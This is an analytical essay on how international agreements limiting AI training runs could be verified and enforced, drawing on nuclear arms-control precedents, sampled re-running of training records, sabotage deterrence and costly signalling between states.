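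In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a measurement that never records the secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inspector would use the measurement to confirm that a warhead due for dismantling matches a reference warhead, perhaps one that inspectors chose from a deployed missile.

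A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead into a grid of detectors. Fewer neutrons get through the denser parts, so the counts would normally form an image of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with enough counts to bring it to a fixed total. For example, if the host expects 300 neutrons to reach a detector and the total is 1,000, it preloads 700. The inspector then sees about 1,000 on every detector if the warhead is genuine, but some readings are too high or too low if it is a fake.

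The host could try to load the detectors to suit a fake warhead, so it has to prepare two sets, and the inspector picks at random which set to use on which warhead. Detectors loaded for the fake would give the wrong reading on the reference warhead, so a cheating host has at most a one in two chance of escaping detection in each test and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping it in ten.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the idea in simulations, and a Princeton team demonstrated it in 2016 with metal cubes instead of warheads. The method proves only that two objects match, so inspectors still need to be sure that the reference warhead is real.

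### Re-running a random sample

The closest equivalent for AI would be a mathematical proof that a training run followed the rules, with no code, data or weights leaving the site. Such proofs exist, but *OVIG* (2026) finds they still require too many resources and are too difficult to use for routine training of large models. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, who favour checks that protect privacy, also expect these proofs to have only narrow uses without a breakthrough.

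*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an alternative, in which a trusted machine repeats a small part of the run. One version would work as follows:

1. The operator divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the weights at the start and end, along with the code and data that it used in between.
2. It computes a hash of every segment and combines them into a single hash, which it gives to the monitor. The hash reveals practically nothing about the record, but it commits the operator to it.
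3. The two governments then choose a sample. Each supplies a random number that it has already committed to, and they combine the numbers so that neither controls the result.
4. The operator sends the chosen segments to the trusted machine, which checks them against the hash.
5. The machine starts from the saved weights, repeats the training steps and compares its result with the weights that the operator recorded.
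6. It tells the monitor only whether they match.

If a share f of the segments is false and the machine re-runs n of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 2% of the segments are false and the machine samples 100, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 200 samples, it is about 98%. These chances hardly depend on the length of the record, so 100 samples work about as well for a million segments as for ten thousand. Sampling therefore takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

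Smaller lies are harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, checking 100 samples gives about a 10% chance of finding a false one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that checking 3,200 samples would raise that chance to 96%.

The number of samples monitors need depends on what the agreement forbids. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so an operator that falsified 2% of its record could hide about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator would need to falsify only 0.08% of the record to hide a forbidden run, and monitors would need about 3,700 samples a year for a 95% chance of detecting the falsification.

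A matching sample shows that the recorded work happened, but not that the chips did nothing else. Monitors would still have to compare the recorded work with the chips' capacity, using the compute accounting described earlier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that an operator could also splice together segments from different runs and present them as one. Each segment would pass, and a random sample would probably miss the few places where they join. Monitors could detect this by applying a test that takes little compute to every segment, such as checking that each one starts with the weights that ended the one before.

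### What engineers have tested

Re-running a computation to check it is hard because chips round their results. A chip that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, and thousands of chips working in parallel don't normally add in a fixed order. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that an honest re-run therefore won't match the original exactly, so a mismatch doesn't prove cheating. Engineers can either tolerate small differences or eliminate them.

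In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) chose to tolerate them. They trained three types of small network, with up to 500,000 weights each, and falsified part of the record in some runs. They then checked each run by re-running a sample of ten segments. When a tenth of the record was false, 31–49% of the forgeries passed, depending on the network, compared with the formula's prediction of up to 35%. When 30% was false, 2–4% passed, and when half was false, none did. Most of the forgeries that passed did so because the sample missed the false segments. In one case the sample included a false segment, but most of it was genuine, and the tolerance was loose enough to let it through.

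This supports the formula but provides little evidence about frontier models, which may have a million times as many weights. Nguyen and colleagues tried only one way of inventing a record. They cite earlier research in which forgers produced records that passed this type of check while using less computing power than honest training. A government could use the computing power it saved this way for a forbidden run. The whole check also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing power as repeating the training, mainly because the monitor carried out a full run of its own for comparison, which would make little sense under a treaty meant to limit such runs.

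In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) eliminated the differences instead. They work for Gensyn, which makes software for reproducing AI computations exactly. The software forces every chip to do its arithmetic in the same order, so anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and get an identical result. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 48 H100s in about a month, at about five times the usual cost. They also published all the data and a copy of the model from every hundredth step, so the project tested whether training can be re-run, but not whether this can be done while keeping the data and model secret.

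A finished model is easier to check. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Nvidia chips can usually reproduce a model's answers exactly without slowing down. The operator has to record the type of chip, the weights, the software and how the chips divided the work. Tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could then check enough samples from even a very large site. This would help monitors catch a cheater who claimed that its chips were serving customers when they were training a model.

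### What both sides would have to trust

The trusted machine is the hardest part to provide. The operator has to believe that nobody can copy its weights and data from the machine, and the monitor has to believe that the operator can't control the machine's output. Information barriers for warheads have the same problem.

Cloud companies already sell a partial solution called a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a chip that hides a computation from the computer's owner and signs a statement of which software it ran. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that this signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer puts into the chip. China would have to trust an American manufacturer, or the United States a Chinese one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that designers have given up some protection against physical attack to keep enclaves fast. That may suit a company renting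 computers from a reputable cloud provider, but not a government whose rival has physical possession of the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers enclaves better suited to small tasks on one chip than to frontier training runs.

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid processors that both sides have to trust. In their design, the device that computes the hashes sends them to the monitor through an optical fibre. A simple optical splitter in the fibre gives a copy of the signal to the operator, who can then confirm, without relying on the monitor's promise, that only hashes are leaving.

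But the design works only if the site has no other connection to the outside world, which monitors would have to confirm by physical inspection. Some information could also leave the site hidden in permitted traffic. Cankaya and colleagues leave the re-running to a separate facility. They had not built the device when they published the design, though they expected a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

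Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would put a compliance check beside each chip. A secure processor would monitor the data going in and out and block any computation that broke the rules, so no detailed records would have to leave the site. The chip would disable itself if someone tampered with it. A government might hesitate to depend on chips that could stop working because of rules its rivals helped write. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose making the design public and requiring an agreed group of countries to approve any change. Ammann helped develop the proposal, so she isn't a neutral judge of it.

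### Better sensors and better spies

A monitored state needs to know that a monitoring tool collects only what the agreement allows. Vaynman calls this *demonstrable control* in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*. A host state can decide where a human inspector walks and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it can't find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is more reassuring because both sides know what it can record.

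Vaynman expects AI tools to do badly by this standard. The monitoring state would have to reveal how a program works to prove that it extracts only permitted facts from a camera's images, which could expose methods that state uses elsewhere. Even the state's engineers may not fully understand what a neural network has learned to detect. She therefore expects AI to help with agreements that states can monitor from outside and to hinder those that need inspections. States may keep using cameras and human observers mainly because everyone understands how much they reveal. She recommends that rivals develop newer tools together from the start.

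Her objection applies less to re-running a sample, because the trusted machine doesn't need AI to compare two sets of weights. The operator can also compute every hash itself, so it knows exactly what the monitor receives.

Vaynman also points out that the evidence of compliance is sometimes itself the secret, which is harder to answer. A list of military bases for inspectors to visit is also a list of targets, and no device can let inspectors use the list without revealing the targets. A declared list of data centres has the same drawback. A government that considers the size of its largest training run a secret can't declare the run without giving the secret away.

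Daley argues that AI will speed up a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear espionage, the restrictions leave doubt about compliance, and the doubt leads to demands for more access. Better analysis helps a monitor find violations, but it also lets the monitor learn more from data that once seemed harmless. For example, a record of when chips were unavailable might show how reliable a country's computing is. A cautious government would therefore offer less data as its rival's AI improved, so a more capable monitor could make agreement less likely.

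### Would filterability break the cycle?

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. Monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the monitor collected, kept and disclosed. Before governments adopted a method, experts would test how much it revealed, including when it was used repeatedly and when its findings were combined with other data.

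Re-running a sample meets this standard quite well for large secrets. A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information. A machine that gave 100 answers a day would release 36,500 bits a year, while a two-terabyte file of weights contains 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If the machine released nothing else, a monitor could not realistically reconstruct the weights from these answers.

Small secrets are harder to protect. Whether a site does military work is a single bit of information, and a monitor might guess it from a sudden change in the number of segments or from an operator's reluctance to submit some of them. Daley acknowledges that filters also can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the answers with what they learn elsewhere.

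Filterability would reduce the fear of espionage but might not reduce doubts about compliance. A politician who distrusts the agreement could still ask whether the machine works or whether the other side has a hidden site. The filter might even increase suspicion, because outside experts could not examine the evidence behind a "yes".

False alarms would strain the system most. If an honest segment failed to match once in 1,000 times, a check of 100 segments would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time. The monitor would want to see the code and data behind the mismatch, which the machine was meant to protect. Exact re-running would avoid most of these alarms, which might justify some of its extra cost. The governments would also need to agree in advance on how to handle a mismatch, perhaps by checking a second sample first and allowing managed access only if that failed too.

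To reduce doubt, Daley also proposes that independent teams test agreed ways of cheating and report how likely monitors were to catch each one, so that governments would have to base new demands for access on evidence. He expects his remedies to slow the cycle but not end it. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he concedes that filterability remains "conjecture" against a state adversary. The tests by Nguyen and colleagues and by Donaghy and colleagues don't change this, since neither involved a government trying to steal secrets or hide a violation.

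The cycle isn't inevitable, since by 1987 the superpowers had agreed to inspections that both had once resisted. Governments could try to weaken it by testing monitoring methods before they negotiate limits. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used these methods in the comprehensive test ban. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. American and Chinese engineers could start by re-running parts of OPEN-1B, whose data and weights are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a secret.

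## Who would punish a violator?

In 1961, when the public debate was about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked what would happen after inspectors caught a state cheating. He thought the debate had left out this harder question. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that detection won't deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction.

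The victim's own government may make it easier for a violator to escape punishment. Iklé expected that it might not want to counter a violation that had already succeeded if doing so would endanger long-term policies that seemed more promising. A president who has staked his reputation on a treaty, and wants the other side's help elsewhere, has good reasons to find the evidence inconclusive. Iklé didn't expect public anger to force a response, because people forget. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) cites an analysis that accuses the United States of "systemic delay" in calling out Russian violations. Trachtenberg opposes arms control with Russia and China altogether, but the long American debates over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile support him on this point.

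### Restoring the balance and going further

In an earlier study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response to a violation. The injured state can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by building the weapons it had given up. Or it can leave the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement.

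Restoration is a weak deterrent. The cheater wins if nobody notices and otherwise returns to where it started, which Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, keeping the agreement is worth 2 to a state, undetected cheating is worth 10, and restoration after detection brings the state back to 0. If d is the chance of detection, the state complies only if:

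10(1 − d) ≤ 2

So d must be at least 80%. A credible penalty can make up for weaker monitoring. If the injured state also imposes a penalty of 3, the condition becomes 10(1 − d) − 3d ≤ 2, and a detection probability of about 62% is enough.

Punishment also hurts the state that imposes it. Iklé thought a government had to show it was ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms competition.

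In an AI agreement, restoration would mean resuming large training runs. A government that signed because it wanted an economic truce could readily make that threat. One that signed because it feared losing control of AI would be threatening to recreate the danger for everyone, including itself, and its rival might not believe the threat. The more a government fears the technology, the more it needs a response that stops the violator's training run instead of matching it.

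### Sanctions, supplies and the Security Council

Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, credited sanctions with helping bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s, but North Korea later built nuclear weapons.

An agreement can also give its members something to lose. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts sales of certain chemicals to states that haven't joined. Advanced chips are an obvious AI equivalent, since few companies make them. A state cut off from new chips would fall behind within a few years, but its existing chips would keep working, so the threat would deter a long programme of cheating better than it would stop a training run in progress. The threat will also weaken if China becomes able to make enough of its own advanced chips.

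Sanctions usually need the support of several countries, which have to feel threatened before they will join. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. If a secret training run could endanger all of humanity, every government would have a reason to help stop it. But many governments might see the violation as just a dispute between two rich countries over who sells the best software.

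Partners also have to believe the evidence. American allies remembered cases where the evidence had been weak, such as the 1998 bombing of a Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the United States linked to chemical weapons. Roberts adds that some governments found it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it. Disputing evidence would be easier still with AI, because an accusation might rest on electricity records and intercepted messages that the accuser wouldn't want to publish.

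The United States and China are among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto sanctions. The Council could therefore order sanctions against a third country that both Washington and Beijing wanted to stop, but not against either of them.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a way round the veto called *snapback*. If one of the parties complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto could bring the sanctions back but couldn't block them. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Snapback could settle who had the legal right to punish Iran, but it couldn't make unwilling governments take part.

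### How often do states break treaties on purpose?

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their treaties, and that most breaches aren't calculated cheating. The text may be ambiguous, or the government may be unable to carry out its promise or need time to adjust. Sanctions do little about any of these problems, so Chayes and Chayes recommended reporting, consultation, technical help and persuasion instead.

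George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They didn't dispute that compliance was high, but argued that this was because most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway. They called the size of the change a treaty demands its *depth*, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because a state gives up more by keeping them and so gains more by breaking them. Trachtenberg repeats a harsher version from the strategist Colin Gray, who liked to say that arms control works best when states need it least. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were less pessimistic, and thought deep cooperation was possible if states were prepared to enforce it.

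A compute cap far above any training run that developers were planning would get almost perfect compliance but change nothing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By its estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, each took four to five times that much compute to train. This would be a deep agreement, so states' good record of keeping shallow treaties is little evidence of whether they would keep this one.

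Chayes and Chayes are probably still right about many of the early disputes. A company might exceed a limit without telling its government, or two governments might count the same run differently. To prevent one such dispute, the MIRI draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher. An enforcement system that treated every miscount as deliberate cheating would soon destroy the agreement. But a deliberate cheater will also claim to have miscounted, and the run can continue while investigators rule out an honest mistake.

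### Why a longer future doesn't always help

The repeated games described earlier suggest that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future. James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that caring about the future can also make an agreement harder to reach. States have to settle the terms before they can enforce them, and the longer they expect to live with those terms, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

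Suppose two versions of an agreement are on the table. A state would get 3 a year from the version it prefers and 2 from the other, while having no agreement gives it 1. If it expects its rival to give way after n years, it will hold out as long as:

δⁿ > 0.5

A state with a discount factor of 0.6 will wait one year, while a more patient state with a factor of 0.9 will wait six. Patience would help a state keep the agreement, but it also delays signing. In practice neither side knows when the other will give way, so both may hold out longer than either intended.

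This is awkward for an AI agreement meant to last for decades, like MIRI's. Each government would bargain hard over a threshold that might preserve an American lead, or over who sits on the body that can change the threshold. A short agreement would be easier to sign, because less would depend on its terms. But as it neared its end, governments would be less discouraged from cheating, because they would have less future cooperation to lose.

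### When power shifts too fast to bargain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained how a coming shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its rival attacks while it is still stronger. Robert Powell generalised the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down.

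The numbers from Coe and Vaynman's model show why. The stakes are worth 20 in total, and conflict is worth 14 to the monitor before the builder has armed. Once armed, the builder could get 13 from conflict, so it will never settle for less. Suppose the monitor learns that the builder will be armed next period unless it attacks now. The builder can offer the monitor everything at stake in this period, which is worth 1, but after that the monitor can expect at most 7:

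1 + 0.95 × 7 = 7.65

The monitor attacks, although this destroys 3 that the two could have shared. The builder would promise to keep its demands modest after arming, but the monitor would have no reason to believe it. If the builder's strength instead grew by the same total amount evenly over 20 periods, and conflict remained as wasteful, the two could avoid war, because no single step would be worth fighting over and the builder could compensate the monitor along the way.

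In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro added that preventive war requires arming to be hard to detect, as well as a large shift in power. States choose whether to arm, and a state has no reason to try if it knows its rival would detect the attempt and attack. Preventive war can also target a state that isn't arming, as in Iraq in 2003.

AI could produce a shift in power that is large, quick and hard to see. Whether it would be large enough is disputed, and Fearon doubts that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. But a government that expected a decisive breakthrough would have the same reasons as the monitor to act early.

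The punisher would also have to act before the training run ends, because a violator can copy a finished AI model to another building or country before any punishment arrives. Force would still have some effect after that, since running a model on a large scale takes many chips and a state that lost them could run fewer copies. But the punisher could never be sure that it had removed the last copy. The Soviet Union could undo its violation at Krasnoyarsk by pulling down the radar, whereas even a credible promise to delete a model would be hard to check.

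### How long a response would take

The MIRI draft sets unusually short deadlines. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the coalition's governing council approves a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The draft doesn't say how long the other steps would take, so the following timeline uses optimistic guesses for those.

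| Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The accused government explains itself | 5 | Draft's deadline |
| The council agrees to an inspection | 3 | Guess |
| Inspectors gain access | 1 | Draft's deadline |
| They inspect and the council reaches a verdict | 7 | Guess |
| A member disables the site by a prepared cyberattack | 2 | Guess |
| **Total** | **18** | |

Monitors therefore have to notice the run at least 18 days before it ends. Assuming the same chip speed as before, the time they have to do this depends on the run's size.

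| Forbidden run | Length | Latest useful day of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 290 days | Day 272 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 29 days | Day 11 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 29 days | Day 11 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 3 days | None |

Sanctions that took six months to hurt would do so in time only against the first run, and only if monitors noticed it by about day 94. The last run would finish before the accused government's explanation was due.

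So a low threshold can't rely on catching training runs. The draft therefore makes any unmonitored cluster more powerful than 16 H100s a violation in itself. A cluster of that size would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Assembling thousands of chips in secret takes much longer than using them for a training run, so the other side has more time to respond if it finds the site during construction.

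Governments could save more time by agreeing on responses in advance. If certain evidence automatically triggered an inspection, this would remove the three days of council debate, which might actually take three months. However, an automatic system will sometimes react to a false alarm.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers, even without a treaty, already deter one another from seizing a monopoly on superintelligence, because each could wreck the others' projects. The paper calls this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

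Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of actions, which starts with a state spying on a rival's AI developers. The state can then covertly sabotage a training run by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. After that, it can openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten other targets. They think cyberattacks would usually be enough. They deny recommending attacks, and present the threat as part of the situation governments need to manage.

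A state could try to protect its project by building underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, cooling would be difficult, and rivals could sabotage the work or threaten something else. Hendrycks and colleagues would discourage such attempts, much as the ABM Treaty discouraged missile defences. They also want governments to agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centres far from cities, and keep advanced chips away from reckless states and groups.

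They doubt that agreements would hold without this threat. They think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and states would break a treaty that nobody backed with force.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a state responds to a nuclear attack, which is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM it has to act on a forecast that an AI project will become dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think such a regime may arise by default, but that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and was able to sabotage it. A government with poor intelligence might overlook a project, and so be unable to deter it, or attack an ordinary data centre by mistake.

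Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this. A state that can threaten sabotage can also demand inspections, so it needn't rely on spies alone. The inspected state has a reason to agree, because openness protects its commercial data centres. They suggest that AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only a verdict. This answer is reasonable, but inspections bring back most of the verification problems that a sabotage regime seemed to avoid, including the fear that inspectors will find targets for an attack.

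*Against racing to AGI* raises a different objection, that sabotage risks military escalation. The risk grows if developers learn to protect their projects from hackers and infiltrators, because the only remaining threat would then be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that states should improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. But better attacks give the other side a reason to improve its defences, and the attackers might not stay ahead.

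The advantage they see in covert attacks also conflicts with deterrence. They note that training runs are unpredictable, which helps to disguise sabotage as a technical fault. If the victim believes it was a fault, it will fix the problem and try again. The attack delays the victim without showing it the consequences of continuing.

MAIM also resembles the restorative measures that Iklé thought too weak. A state whose project fails loses only the money it spent and can start over. If the project costs 1 and success is worth 10, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 90%. If rivals added a penalty worth 5, a chance above 60% would be enough to deter it. Threats against other assets, at the top of the ladder, would add such a penalty, but they are the most likely to start a war.

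### A treaty with permission to use force

The MIRI draft combines verification with explicit clauses on the use of force. The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit other members and would oversee a technical body with its own staff. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If the technical body couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would also keep using their own intelligence services.

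If the council found a violation, it could demand extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls *Protective Actions*. These include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A state should normally try economic and diplomatic pressure first. It would have to announce what it was targeting and what would make it stop, and it couldn't use the action to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

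These clauses would constrain small countries more than China or the United States. Every active decision of the council, including approval of a challenge inspection, requires consensus. If a small country were hiding a cluster, the United States and China could order an inspection and enforce the result together, but either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but in practice the two most important members could prevent any in their own.

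The draft lets a member take Protective Actions on its own if it has credible evidence, which returns the two governments to self-help. The council is supposed to review each action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat on the council could block a finding against itself. The promise not to retaliate faces the usual problem under anarchy, since nobody could hold a nuclear-armed state to it after foreign missiles had hit its territory.

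The draft also presumes that any unauthorised work above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a violator can't excuse itself by arguing about its intentions. But a company that slightly exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mistake could then expose its country to an attack, although the draft requires any action to be necessary and proportionate.

The draft's legal basis for force is Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most international lawyers would struggle to apply those words to a training run. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

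MIRI accepts that governments have no political will to adopt the agreement today. It defends the clauses on force by arguing that states would consider such measures anyway, and that written conditions might limit their abuse. Such conditions could plausibly limit abuse in attacks on third countries, where the two great powers could restrain each other, but they offer much less protection if one of those powers is the target.

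### What attacks on nuclear programmes have achieved

Attacks have delayed nuclear programmes, but they have seldom ended the desire for a weapon. Syria isn't known to have rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Israel also destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but that strike may have backfired. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb until the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret programme.

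The United States and Israel reportedly used the computer worm Stuxnet to destroy many of Iran's enrichment centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded its nuclear programme. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States attacked the underground plant at Fordow and two other sites. In July the Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set the programme back by up to two years.

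Just before the war, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than ten times the amount the agency counts as enough for one bomb. The strikes badly damaged Iran's means of producing enriched uranium, but they left the fate of the existing stockpile uncertain and made it harder to monitor. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the strikes, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was. Monitoring also suffered in Iraq in 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed suspected weapons sites after disputes over inspections, and inspectors stayed away for almost four years.

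A data centre is in some ways an easier target than Fordow. It is large, usually above ground and full of equipment that only a few companies can replace. An attack before the end of a training run could cause a long delay. After training, the problem of the missing uranium would be worse, because a trained model, unlike uranium, can be copied. The violator would also learn to use smaller, better hidden sites next time, and would probably expel the inspectors.

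Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when these attacks took place. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A strike on a Chinese or American data centre today would hit a country that could retaliate with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads. Before taking that risk, a government would have to be very sure that the training run was dangerous and that no copy of the model would survive.

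## How can a state show that it means to comply?

A government has little reason to attack a rival's data centre if it believes that the work inside complies with the agreement. Inspections can provide some assurance, but they won't catch everything, so the rival also wants to convince the government that it has no wish to cheat, which is easiest to do by saying so.

Fearon explains in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that a rival learns nothing from a mere promise to comply, because a government that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

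In July 1914 Russia had difficulty making a threat credible. Germany's foreign secretary told his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but German leaders expected Russia to make such threats whether or not it would fight.

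*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) shows that statements can sometimes change what states believe about each other's intentions. A threat may drive the other side to arm or find allies, so states have a reason not to threaten lightly, which helps explain why governments believe some threats. But a promise to comply provokes no such reaction, so a state that plans to cheat can make one too.

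In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis separated signals from *indices*. Jervis's signals, such as diplomatic notes, have meaning only because both sides understand what they stand for, so a liar can send them as easily as anyone else. An index is behaviour that observers think is tied to a state's real abilities or intentions, such as an army scrapping the bridges it would need for an invasion. Indices are better evidence, but a state that knows what its rival looks for can sometimes fake them. If monitors judged compliance by a data centre's electricity use, a cheat would train its models somewhere else. Later theorists mostly use "signal" for both, and ask what a liar would lose by sending it.

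### A price that only a cheat would refuse to pay

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an honest state, which gets a stable agreement, and 14 to a cheat, which gets the agreement and a secret lead. Suppose also that both can send a signal, such as a large payment towards an international inspectorate, that costs each of them the same amount.

| Cost of the signal to each | Honest state | Cheat |
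|---|---|---|
| 5 | Pays, and is 5 better off | Pays, and is 9 better off |
| 12 | Refuses | Pays, and is 2 better off |
| 16 | Refuses | Refuses |

No price separates the two. At 12 the result is perverse, because only the cheat pays.

Opening data centres to inspectors might cost the honest state 3, through disruption and lost commercial secrets. It might cost the cheat 15, because inspectors could find the forbidden run. The honest state opens its data centres because doing so leaves it 7 better off. The cheat refuses because it would end up 1 worse off. In general, a signal separates the two if it costs the honest state less than 10 and the cheat more than 14.

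This works only if the cheating state has something to hide in those buildings. If it could move the run to a secret site at a cost of 6, and the visits then cost it 3, the same as they cost an honest state, its total cost would be 9 and it would let the inspectors in.

Suppose one cheat in five can do this, and that before the signal a government puts the chance that its rival is honest at 0.3. Out of 100 such rivals, all 30 honest ones would open their data centres, and so would 14 of the 70 cheats:

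trust after the signal = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

That is just above the 2/3 that the stag hunt required. If one cheat in four could imitate the signal, trust would reach only 0.63. The stag hunt also depends on what the rival will do, and even an honest rival may arm out of fear. If an honest rival would hold back 95% of the time, the chance of restraint is about 0.65, which is below 2/3, so each side also has to reassure the other.

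A second signal would raise trust from 0.68 to about 0.91 if a cheat needed a separate deception to imitate it and again had a one in five chance of succeeding. It would add nothing if the same secret site let the cheat imitate both signals.

Refusing to send a signal is weaker evidence that a state means to cheat than it seems, because honest states also have secrets. If half of honest states would refuse to open their data centres, a refusal lowers trust only from 0.3 to 0.21. American officials gave this too little weight when they judged Iraq.

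### Paying now or paying later

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A leader *ties hands* by making a commitment that they would suffer for breaking, usually because the public would punish them. A leader *sinks costs* by immediately spending money that they can't recover whatever happens next, for example to mobilise troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either method.

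Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops not only sinks costs but also ties a state's hands, because it improves the state's chances in a war and so makes fighting more attractive. In his model, this combination makes bluffing possible. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that leaders usually avoid tying their hands.

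Fearon was mainly concerned with threats, and sinking costs works much less well for promises of restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) shows this in a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state has even more to gain from preventing an early attack than a peaceful state does, because it intends to exploit its lead later. So it would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful state would, as the cheat does in the table.

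A penalty that falls only on a state that breaks its word is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that states place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the state complied. Suppose each side in the earlier example deposits 28, and monitors would catch a cheat half the time. A cheat would expect to lose 14, which cancels its gain. An honest state with a 2% chance of being wrongly found guilty would expect to lose only 0.56.

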